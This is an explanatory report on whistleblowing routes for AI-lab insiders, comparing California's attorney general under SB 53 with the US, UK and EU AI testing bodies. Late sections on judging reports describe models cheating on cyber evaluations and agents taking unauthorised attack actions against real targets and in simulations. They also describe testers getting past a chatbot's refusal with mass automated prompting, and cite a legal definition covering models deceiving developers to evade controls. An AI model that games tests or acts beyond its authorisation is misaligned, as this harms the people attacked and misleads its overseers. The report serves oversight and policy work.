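# Attorneys General and AI Safety Institutes as Recipients of AI Risk Disclosures

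## What an insider's disclosure contains and who might receive it

A disclosure is a report by an insider about a danger or a breach of law at an AI company. The insider might be a safety researcher who has watched an unreleased model do something alarming in a test, or an engineer who knows that a safety claim on the company's website is untrue. Within government, the recipient may be a law-enforcement office, such as the attorney general of a US state, or a technical body, meaning an organisation whose staff test and study AI models. An attorney general can force a company to hand over documents but may have nobody on staff who can interpret a model evaluation. A technical body has staff who can, but in the United States and Britain it cannot make the company act on what they find.

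Governments have reason to want these reports, because outsiders see little of what happens in an AI company before it releases a model. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for people drafting such laws, cites an estimate from other industries that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. These figures may not carry over to AI, because auditors already know how to look for fraud. But the gap between what insiders and outsiders know is probably wider in AI.

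### Protection from retaliation and a working channel

Whistleblower law is meant to protect insiders from punishment by their employers and to get their reports to an office that will read them and act. Legislators have put most of their effort into preventing punishment.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful AI models, a company may not retaliate against certain employees for reporting a serious danger to a protected recipient. Protected recipients are the state's attorney general, "a federal authority", a superior, and a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), existing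 protections tend to apply only when the whistleblower reports on an appropriate topic and follows the established procedure. An insider who reports an appropriate concern to the wrong office may therefore have no protection.

Very little of this specifies what the attorney general must do with the report. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary of the employee reports it has reviewed, and it may pass individual reports on to other parts of government. SB 53 sets no date by which the insider must hear back, although a large developer's own internal channel must give the insider monthly updates. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also lists the state's whistleblower hotline among the attorney general's existing duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the attorney general's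 task there is to refer calls to the appropriate government authority. If the caller says that a model could help someone build a weapon, the appropriate authority is unclear. The institute could identify no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks.

The EU's general whistleblowing directive is more demanding on this point. Ganz and Koch note that it requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. They argue that without deadlines insiders assume nothing will happen, and that this assumption is the main reason they stay quiet.

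Some evidence suggests that fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act on a report are two of the main things that deter insiders from disclosing. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took 30 well-known whistleblower cases at random from public lists, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Each deterrent appeared in somewhere between 40% and 80% of cases, and employers retaliated in 57–67% of them. The sample is small, and because it includes only people who eventually spoke up and got results, it may understate both deterrents.

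The evidence specific to AI is weak. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, an opinion article by Ganz and Koch, reports a survey of employees at leading labs in which every respondent had little or no confidence that government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the organisation that ran the survey, and the article does not give the number of respondents. Still, a law against retaliation would not address this doubt.

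### Three kinds of content

What a disclosure contains has a lot to do with which office can use it.

The most familiar kind of disclosure reports a breach of law. Suppose a company announces that its new model gives no real help with chemical weapons, but an insider has seen internal tests in which it did. Under SB 53, a developer of the most powerful models may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from those models or about how it manages that risk. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Lawyers can do much of the work on such a report by comparing the public statement with the internal record, but they may need a specialist to judge whether the test result contradicts the statement.

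A disclosure may also concern a serious danger that breaks no law. For example, an insider may believe that an unreleased model could help a novice make a pathogen and that the planned safeguards are too weak, although the company has met every legal duty and said nothing false. Ordinary whistleblower law is poorly suited to such disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that general state laws may protect employees only when they report conduct that violates another law, and for a new kind of danger there may be no such law. The Institute for Law & AI puts California's general statute in this group and contrasts it with New York's, which also covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

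SB 53 closes part of the gap, but how much depends on its definitions. It defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. That list is probably longer now.

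A catastrophic risk, in the same law, is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident also has to involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
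- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The California Legislature excluded risks from information already publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

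Where no law has been broken, only a covered employee is protected when reporting a danger of this sort, meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. That could include most of a lab's security and safety staff or only a handful of people, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that a court may have to decide. The institute also objects that a risk of 49 deaths falls short of the threshold, that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition however much damage it does, and that hundreds of deaths may also fall outside it if they come through separate events. It worries that insiders will keep quiet because they cannot put a number on a new and uncertain risk. That seems right to the extent that the insider has to estimate the risk alone, though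 the law requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof.

Finally, a disclosure may itself contain secret or hazardous information. Hazardous information means details that could help someone cause serious harm if they spread, whether or not a government has classified them. An insider who wants to prove the point about pathogens, for example, might attach the transcript in which the model gives working instructions. Other attachments might reveal trade secrets, such as how the company trains its models. A disclosure can combine this kind of content with either of the others, as when a report of a false safety statement includes the dangerous transcript that shows the statement is false. The California Legislature found that employee reports may contain information that could threaten public safety if it became public, and it exempted the reports from the state's public records law.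 An insider can remove the dangerous details, but the recipient then has much less to check.

### The offices

Every US state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, elected by voters in most states. The office's lawyers investigate and sue companies, including AI companies, over fraud and deceptive advertising, among other things. (The US Attorney General, who heads the federal Justice Department, is a different official.) California's attorney general matters most here, partly because most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in the state and partly because only that office can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53.

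The American technical body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it stayed within NIST and became industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research.

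Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the president made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI on 29 September 2026. By late October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) was using the center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly the same as the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". It includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

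The US center for AI safety is a small and rather unsettled office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research. It also had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

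The UK AI Security Institute has a steadier history. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as the successor to its Frontier AI Taskforce, and renamed it in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and it tests leading models before their release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It still has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

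The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Office combines technical and legal roles. Its staff study general-purpose models, and it enforces the Act against the companies that make them. It also has its own reporting channel, a secure inbox where people with a professional connection to those companies can anonymously submit reports in any EU language and answer follow-up questions. In principle, then, one office can receive a disclosure, work out whether it is true and open a case, although its powers extend only as far as the AI Act does.

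### What a recipient needs

Ganz and Koch, who have both advised the EU AI Office on its reporting channel, come closest to providing a checklist for recipients. They want agencies to have technical AI expertise or ready access to it, keep the information and the insider's identity confidential, meet deadlines, and use independent fact-finders. They also think an agency's power to act is as important as the protections for insiders. Adding the protected route an insider needs to make the disclosure gives five requirements: a legal route, competence, authority, secure handling and independence.

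A legal route lets an insider reach the office without being fired or sued. Competence is the ability to tell whether a claim about a model is true and how much it matters, using the office's own staff or outside experts it can call on quickly. Authority is the power to demand answers from the company and, if the answers are bad, to change what the company does. An office can be strong in one of these and weak in another. The Institute for Law & AI finds that California's attorney general has a protected route for reports of catastrophic risk but no clear mandate to intervene when the company has broken no law.

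Secure handling means that the office keeps a dangerous transcript from spreading and keeps the employer from learning who sent it. Independence is harder to check from outside. The office should be independent of the companies it may have to confront and of politicians who would rather it left those companies alone. This can be difficult for a technical body if its scientists see new models only because developers choose to show them, since they could lose that access by taking an employee's side.

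## Which reports each office is set up to receive

An insider who wants legal protection has to send the right kind of report to the right office. In California, the right office depends mainly on whether the company has broken a law.

### California's two sections

Two sections of California's Labor Code protect insiders, and they cover different people and reports. The older one, section 1102.5, applies in every industry. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) bars employers from punishing any employee for telling "a government or law enforcement agency" about something the employee has reasonable cause to believe violates a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule. The same protection covers telling a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, and testifying to a public body that is holding an inquiry.

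SB 53 added section 1107.1, which applies only to frontier developers and their covered employees. It protects reports that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. It also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The only recipients it lists outside the company are the attorney general and "a federal authority". A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from reporting to either.

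An engineer on a product team who finds that the company lied about a safety test can report the lie to almost any government office, because it breaches SB 53, a state statute. If the same engineer thinks a model is dangerous but cannot point to a breach, neither section helps. A member of the safety team could take the same worry to the attorney general if the danger is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk.

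The newer section covers more models than the rest of SB 53. The company's own duties concern frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the employee provisions apply to "foundation models", which are general-purpose models of any size. A covered employee can therefore report a danger from one of a frontier developer's smaller models, although the company has no duty to publish a risk assessment for it.

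The older section, 1102.5, does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. This exception could hurt AI insiders because much of what a researcher might attach to a report, such as training details or internal test results, is arguably a trade secret. Section 1107.1 has no such exception in its text, so a covered employee would probably do better relying on it. The engineer on the product team has only section 1102.5, and would be safer describing the breach than attaching the documents that prove it.

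### The hotline

SB 53 lets covered employees use a telephone hotline that the attorney general already ran for other purposes, rather than creating a new government channel for insiders. Under the hotline law (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*, 2026), the office takes calls about possible violations of state or federal law and about companies that fail in their duties to shareholders, investors or employees. The California Legislature set up the hotline to refer reported violations to the agency that handles them, so it is poorly suited to reports of dangers that break no law.

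The hotline law requires the attorney general or the agency that receives a call to keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer, but only during the initial review. This duty covers calls but not letters, and it does not entitle anyone to stay anonymous. Some commentary understates how much confidentiality a caller gets. The Institute for Law & AI writes that the outside channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality, and *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) similarly finds almost nothing in SB 53 that keeps an insider's identity secret, which is a fair reading of SB 53 alone.

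Insiders may not know that they can use the hotline for this. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's model workplace notice, *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, gives the hotline number but describes a whistleblower as someone who reports a breach of law or unsafe working conditions. It predates SB 53 and does not mention dangers to the public. SB 53 therefore makes frontier developers tell covered employees about their rights separately, either with a notice on permanent display at work or in writing every year. Researchers who are unsure whether they are covered might get some indication from whether the company sends them the yearly notice, though the company's view would not bind a court.

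### Why companies and insiders report to different offices

Companies send their own reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large frontier developers also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal for both kinds of report. Members of the public can also report incidents there, but OES is only required to review reports from developers.

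Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An insider's warning about a harm that has not happened yet goes to the attorney general, while OES may have the company's own assessment of the same risk. The two offices may pass incident reports and employee reports on to other parts of government, but SB 53 does not require them to.

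The Institute for Law & AI finds it "perhaps unusual" that insiders cannot take reports of catastrophic risk to OES. An insider can still fill in the public's form. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who discloses that the company hid an incident it had a duty to report, because OES is a government agency and hiding the incident breaks the law. An employee who only expects an incident is not protected when reporting to OES.

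SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident in two different ways. Suppose someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the theft costs the company a fortune but injures nobody. This is a critical safety incident under the definition used to decide which employees are covered, so the staff who guard the weights probably count as covered. The definition used for company reporting excludes it because the theft must result in death or bodily injury. The company therefore does not have to report the theft, and an employee who wants to tell the attorney general must have reasonable cause to believe that it creates a catastrophic risk or reveals some other breach of SB 53.

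### How the split came about

Earlier bills would have sent both kinds of report to the attorney general. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to report safety incidents to that office within 72 hours and send it a signed statement of compliance every year. Insiders could have reported to the attorney general or to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The bill would have protected employees and corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. They could have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even if their employer had broken no law. Either official could have published a complaint, with sensitive details removed, if that served the public interest.

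SB 1047, a more ambitious bill, would also have created a Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in AI safety, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The board would have approved regulations on which models the law covered, among other work, but it was not a listed recipient of insiders' reports. The bill directed those to the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner, whose offices specialize in law and employment.

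SB 53 began in much the same way. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis for legislators, described a bill that would have the attorney general run the incident-reporting system and allow the office to update the definition of a large developer. By then the bill had added "a federal authority" to the list of recipients and dropped the Labor Commissioner. It still protected all of a large developer's employees, and it barred the developer from using contracts to silence outside organisations that helped it assess catastrophic risk.

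Amendments in early September changed most of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill a second time that month. Incident reports now went to OES, and the Department of Technology only advised the legislature on definitions. The committee explained that the bill's supporters had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. Its list of concessions included the removal of contractors and of the attorney general's power to issue regulations, but not the move of incident reports. A plausible reason for the move is that OES already handled emergencies and housed the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which now hosts the reporting portal. By then the clause on insiders' reports protected fewer employees and set a higher bar for reports of danger, but it named the same two outside recipients. The division between the two offices therefore looks more like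 a by-product of late amendments than a judgement that lawyers are best placed to assess warnings about AI.

### The attorney general's yearly report

Under the statute, the attorney general must produce an anonymised yearly summary of covered employees' disclosures from 1 January 2027, and OES must produce a similar report on incidents. One passage in the committee's September analysis assigns both reports to OES, contrary to the statute.

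The attorney general must leave out of the summary anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, a covered employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security. The summary covers only disclosures that the office has reviewed, so it might not include a call that hotline staff passed straight to another agency. It also need not include a report from an employee outside the covered group who relied on section 1102.5.

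With so few frontier developers, the report may contain little more than a count and some broad categories. Even a count would help legislators see whether insiders use the channel. A low number would be hard to interpret, though, because it could mean that the labs are behaving well or that staff do not know about the hotline or do not trust it.

### Which attorney general, and which federal authority

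The text of SB 53 largely settles that "the Attorney General" means California's, though Luskin argues that the statute leaves unclear whether it means the state or federal one. The same official must report to California's legislature each year and is the only person who can sue for the statute's civil penalties, and a state legislature would not give those jobs to the US Attorney General. The ambiguity would do an insider little harm anyway, because the US Attorney General is surely a federal authority, and a covered employee who told either official would be protected.

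SB 53 does not define "a federal authority," and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt whether the term includes members of Congress. More important for this comparison, it is unclear whether the term includes CAISI, the center that tests AI models. CAISI is certainly a federal office, but it works with companies through voluntary agreements and cannot order them to do anything, so an employer might argue that it is not an "authority."

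An employer could argue that an authority must have legal power over the matter, because SB 53's separate 24-hour rule for companies refers to "an authority, including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction". The employee could reply that the clause on insiders' reports doesn't mention jurisdiction, and that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. The employee's reading seems better, because it would be strange to protect a report to any federal police force but not to the federal office that tests models for these dangers. Still, an insider who relied on that reading would be taking a risk until a court agreed with it.

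If the company has broken a state or federal law, section 1102.5 protects a report to any government agency, and CAISSI is part of one. The uncertainty arises only when a covered employee wants to report a danger that breaks no law. CAISSI's technical staff would be most useful for those reports, but the cautious course would be to report to California's attorney general.

### New York

New York's law on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027 without a whistleblower section. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general, but amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 removed that protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes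 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports the removal but dates it to an earlier amendment.

Companies will report to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers will also send summaries of their internal risk assessments. As in California, the office must let members of the public report incidents, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The office can share what it receives with the attorney general. It can also write regulations, including further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps set up a channel for insiders later. New protection from retaliation would probably need a statute.

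New York's general whistleblower law already covers serious dangers even when no law has been broken, so the loss of the section matters less. The law also protects contractors, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the danger can be to a single person. An insider in New York whose concern falls short of SB 53's threshold therefore has a clearer route to government than one in California, despite California's specialised law.

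### The federal bill

A federal law could give insiders the same protection in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. PolicySoup's page on the bill lists it as still in committee. In July 2026 campaigners were still urging Congress to pass it.

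The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report weaknesses in security, breaches of federal law connected with AI, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. There is no threshold of 50 deaths. The version before the U.S. Congress lists these outside recipients:

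- the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress.

In a federal bill, "the Attorney General" means the US Attorney General. The bill's text refers only to "the appropriate regulatory official" and does not limit the agencies to federal ones, although the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, describes the officials on the list as federal. A state attorney general's office enforces the law, so it could well count as a law enforcement agency.

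Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill, propose removing the doubt by adding state regulators and state attorneys general to the list. They link this to a larger change, which would extend the bill's protection to reports about breaches of any state law on AI. As drafted, the bill protects reports about breaches of federal law, while most of the new rules on AI come from states. Someone who reported that a lab was ignoring its published safety framework, in breach of SB 53, might have no protection under the federal act. Without the larger change, adding state attorneys general would do less good, since the act would protect reports to them about breaches of federal law but not of the state laws they enforce.

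They also object to the words about failing to respond appropriately. An insider would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. This seems a serious problem for reports about AI, because a lab will usually have done something about a known risk and the dispute will be over whether it was enough.

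CAISI fits the bill's list of recipients less well than it fits California's. It is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency, and its staff are not clearly regulatory officials. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, an insider might have firmer protection for reporting a dangerous model to a member of Congress than to CAISI, which tests models for the government.

### The EU AI Office

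Of the three technical bodies, only the EU AI Office has a channel built for insiders. The European Commission opened this anonymous inbox to employees and contractors on 24 November 2025. Three dedicated staff handle the reports on the same timetable as the EU's general whistleblowing directive, with an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months.

The channel is for reporting breaches of the AI Act, not dangers in general. In practice, this limit excludes fewer reports than it would in California, because the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A danger that a company has neglected will therefore often be a breach.

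For its first eight months, the channel offered confidentiality but no general protection from retaliation for reports under the AI Act. That protection was due to begin on 2 August 2026, when the Act's link to the whistleblowing directive was to take effect. The Act set that date, so no further decision by the Commission was needed. The directive works through national laws, so an insider who lost their job would have to bring a claim in a national court. The directive also covers relatives who might suffer for the report, which SB 53 does not.

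None of this gives much protection to the many lab employees who work in California. They can use the inbox, but the AI Office is not on SB 53's list of recipients, and section 1102.5 covers breaches of state and federal law, not European law. California's statutes would probably not protect an engineer in San Francisco who told the AI Office that their employer had broken the AI Act, unless the report also showed a breach of American law. The engineer's main defence would be to stay anonymous.

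### Britain's list of prescribed persons

Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety without showing that the employer has broken the law. Choosing a recipient is harder. The simplest route outside the company is to a "prescribed person", an office that the government has officially listed for a particular subject. The Information Commissioner, for example, is listed for data protection.

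The AI Security Institute was not on the list as of 2025. Many of the bodies on it are regulators, and the institute has always said it is not one. A worker who reported to the institute would have to pass a stricter test to be protected. They would have to believe the information was substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and show that going to the institute was reasonable in the circumstances. Normally they would also need to have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The test is easier for exceptionally serious failures, and some AI dangers might qualify, but the worker would not know until a tribunal ruled.

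Adding the institute to the list would be a small legal change that would remove most of this uncertainty. It might also make the institute's work harder, because the institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models and would become an official recipient of complaints about them.

### The routes compared

| Recipient | Who has protection | What they may report | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
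| California attorney general | Covered employees; any employee for a breach of law | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breach of law | Hotline calls are confidential during the initial review; no right to anonymity |
| California OES | Any employee | Breach of law only | Confidential portal; no right to anonymity |
| CAISSI | Any employee in California for a breach of law; covered employees for a danger, if it counts as a "federal authority" | Breach of state or federal law; perhaps danger from a catastrophic risk | No rule in SB 53 |
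| New York's financial services office and attorney general | Employees and contractors, under the state's general law | Breach of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | No dedicated channel for AI insiders |
| US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, under the federal bill (not yet law) | Current and former employees; independent contractors | Security weaknesses; breach of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial danger | Depends on the office |
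| EU AI Office | People with a professional connection to a model provider; protection from retaliation due from August 2026 | Breach of the AI Act | Yes, with two-way contact through the inbox |
| UK AI Security Institute | Workers who pass the stricter test for recipients not on the official list | Breach of law; danger to health or safety | No rule specific to the institute |

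## The technical skill needed to judge a report

When a report reaches an office through a protected route, someone there has to work out whether it is true and how much it matters. For example, an insider who believes that an unreleased model could help a novice make a pathogen might send a summary of an internal test, a transcript in which the model gives instructions, and an email in which a manager calls the result acceptable.

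A lawyer can establish who wrote the email and who else saw it, and compare it with what the company told the public. The summary and the transcript are harder to judge, because their meaning depends on how the company ran the test.

### Reading the results and logs

A test of a modern model usually produces a score and a log of what the model wrote and did. The log may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A reader who sees only the score can overestimate or underestimate the model's ability. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that has estimated the cost of the US center's work, evaluators must read through hundreds of pages of this reasoning. They check, for example, whether the model solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was flawed.

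In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A high score may therefore mean that a model is dangerous, or only that it found a shortcut through the test.

The logs are so long that the UK institute writes software to help people read them. One of its tools, Transect, helps an evaluator follow what a model did, find the parts that need a closer look, and check an interpretation against the transcript. The tool is open-source, so an attorney general's office could use it, but somebody there would still have to be able to recognize cheating.

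### Checking whether the test supports the claim

A company might say that its model refuses to help with biological weapons and cite a test as evidence. How much the test shows depends on how hard the testers tried to get past the refusals. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK institute asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused at first, and a company that stopped testing there would have recorded a pass. The experts then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe.

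Testers also choose how much computing power a model may use on each task. The AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limits changes both the measured ability of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Results also depend on the software and tools testers give the model, and the Institute for Progress notes that finding the most effective set-up takes experimentation. A specialist would therefore ask what limits the company set and whether a real attacker would face them.

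The insider's evidence needs the same checks. The company may have run the test on a version without the safeguards it plans to release. The instructions in the transcript may be wrong. They may also already be in textbooks, in which case SB 53 would probably not count the danger as a catastrophic risk. A lawyer can't determine whether the instructions are correct or already in textbooks, and a biologist can do so better than an AI engineer.

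### Asking what is missing

A company may hand over every document it has and still leave out important choices behind its safety claims. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that safety work involves choosing what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Companies do not have to disclose these as choices. A file of successful tests might look the same whether the company stopped because it had answered the question or because the release date was close. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling companies how to make them.

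Insiders are especially useful here, since they may have been present when the company decided to stop. Lawyers are also good at much of this work, because they know how to ask who made a decision, who objected and what earlier drafts contained. They will have more trouble noticing a test that nobody ran. Someone who evaluates models for biological risk would expect a comparison with what a novice can find using a search engine, and would ask about it if it were missing.

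### Repeating the test

The most direct check is to run the test again. This requires people who can set it up, enough computing power and, most importantly, access to the model. If the company has not released the model, an outside office can test it only if the company cooperates or the law compels the company to provide access. A later, public version may be a poor substitute because the company may have retrained it or added safeguards since the insider saw the problem, so failing to reproduce the result on that version is fairly weak evidence that the insider was wrong.

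An office with access and a standing team can work quickly. The New York Times reports that the UK institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute also released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, which the company withheld from the public because of its hacking ability.

Running the test can be dangerous. In 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an investigation into why the model involved, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which is an attack on a target through software it relies on. The institute has since tightened the security of its testing environment and says work remains. An attorney general's office should probably not repeat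 such a test on its own computers.

### Estimating how serious the danger is

Someone also has to estimate how many people could be hurt by what the model can do. The estimate depends on who could get access to the model, which safeguards would remain, and how much an attacker would still have to do without the model's help.

Tests that imitate a whole attack make the estimate easier. One of the UK institute's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. According to The New York Times, models from Anthropic and OpenAI can complete it much faster. A lawyer can understand that comparison without help. The estimate is harder in biology, because nobody can ethically let a novice finish making a pathogen to see whether the instructions work.

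The estimate should also account for how soon others will have the same capability. The AI Security Institute tested two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that pattern holds, delaying one company's model may provide a few months to prepare, and an office that takes a year to assess a report could finish after the capability has spread.

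Some of the necessary knowledge lies outside AI. The Institute for Progress expects the US center to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks together with departments such as Homeland Security and Energy, which have expertise in those weapons. Even a well-staffed technical body would need outside help with the pathogen report.

### What the technical bodies have

The American, British and European bodies have all recruited strong people, but they differ greatly in size and in how they get access to models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which still uses the older name for the US center, gives the center's staff size only as a ratio to the UK institute's. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* reports the figures for the EU AI Office, which come from a European commissioner's reply to a member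 of the European Parliament.

| | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 40 in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 |
| Yearly funding | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | £66 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, often before release | Compulsory where necessary, since August 2026 |

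Judging by the UK institute's numbers, CAISI has a few dozen people at most. They include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer reports that many regard the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

Published comparisons of the two budgets differ because they count different funding. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave CAISI $10 million, and the center also had half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government fund for modernising technology. ABC News counts only the money from Congress and puts the UK institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer includes the loan and puts it at almost six times.

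The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The higher figure is close to what Britain spends, as expected, since the think tank checked its estimates against staffing at the UK institute. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 was $27 million, about enough for the basic evaluations.

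In July 2026, CAISI and the UK institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyberattacks. This shows that CAISI can measure a dangerous capability and compare it across models. It is weaker evidence that CAISI could check an insider's claim about an unreleased American model, which it could access only with the company's agreement. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explaining why. An insider at one of those companies may now find it hard to tell whether CAISI can test the model they want to report on.

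Transformer also notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and a related model, Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that the UK institute's larger team gets more done, but it is not a fair measure of the ability of CAISI's staff, because the companies write these documents and CAISI may have passed on findings privately.

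The center can get some technical help from industry. In October 2026 FedScoop reported that Scale, an AI company, had published DualChem through a partnership with the center. DualChem is a test meant to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry. With a shared test like this, an office would not need to invent its own, but it could not use the test to learn whether a particular company had run its internal tests honestly.

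The UK's AI Security Institute has the best resources of the three for repeating a test. It says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in Britain's public research and supercomputing programmes, though that figure is the value of the programmes, which it shares with other users. In September 2026 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which found that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Checking an insider's report that a new model misbehaves when given a lot of freedom would take much the same work.

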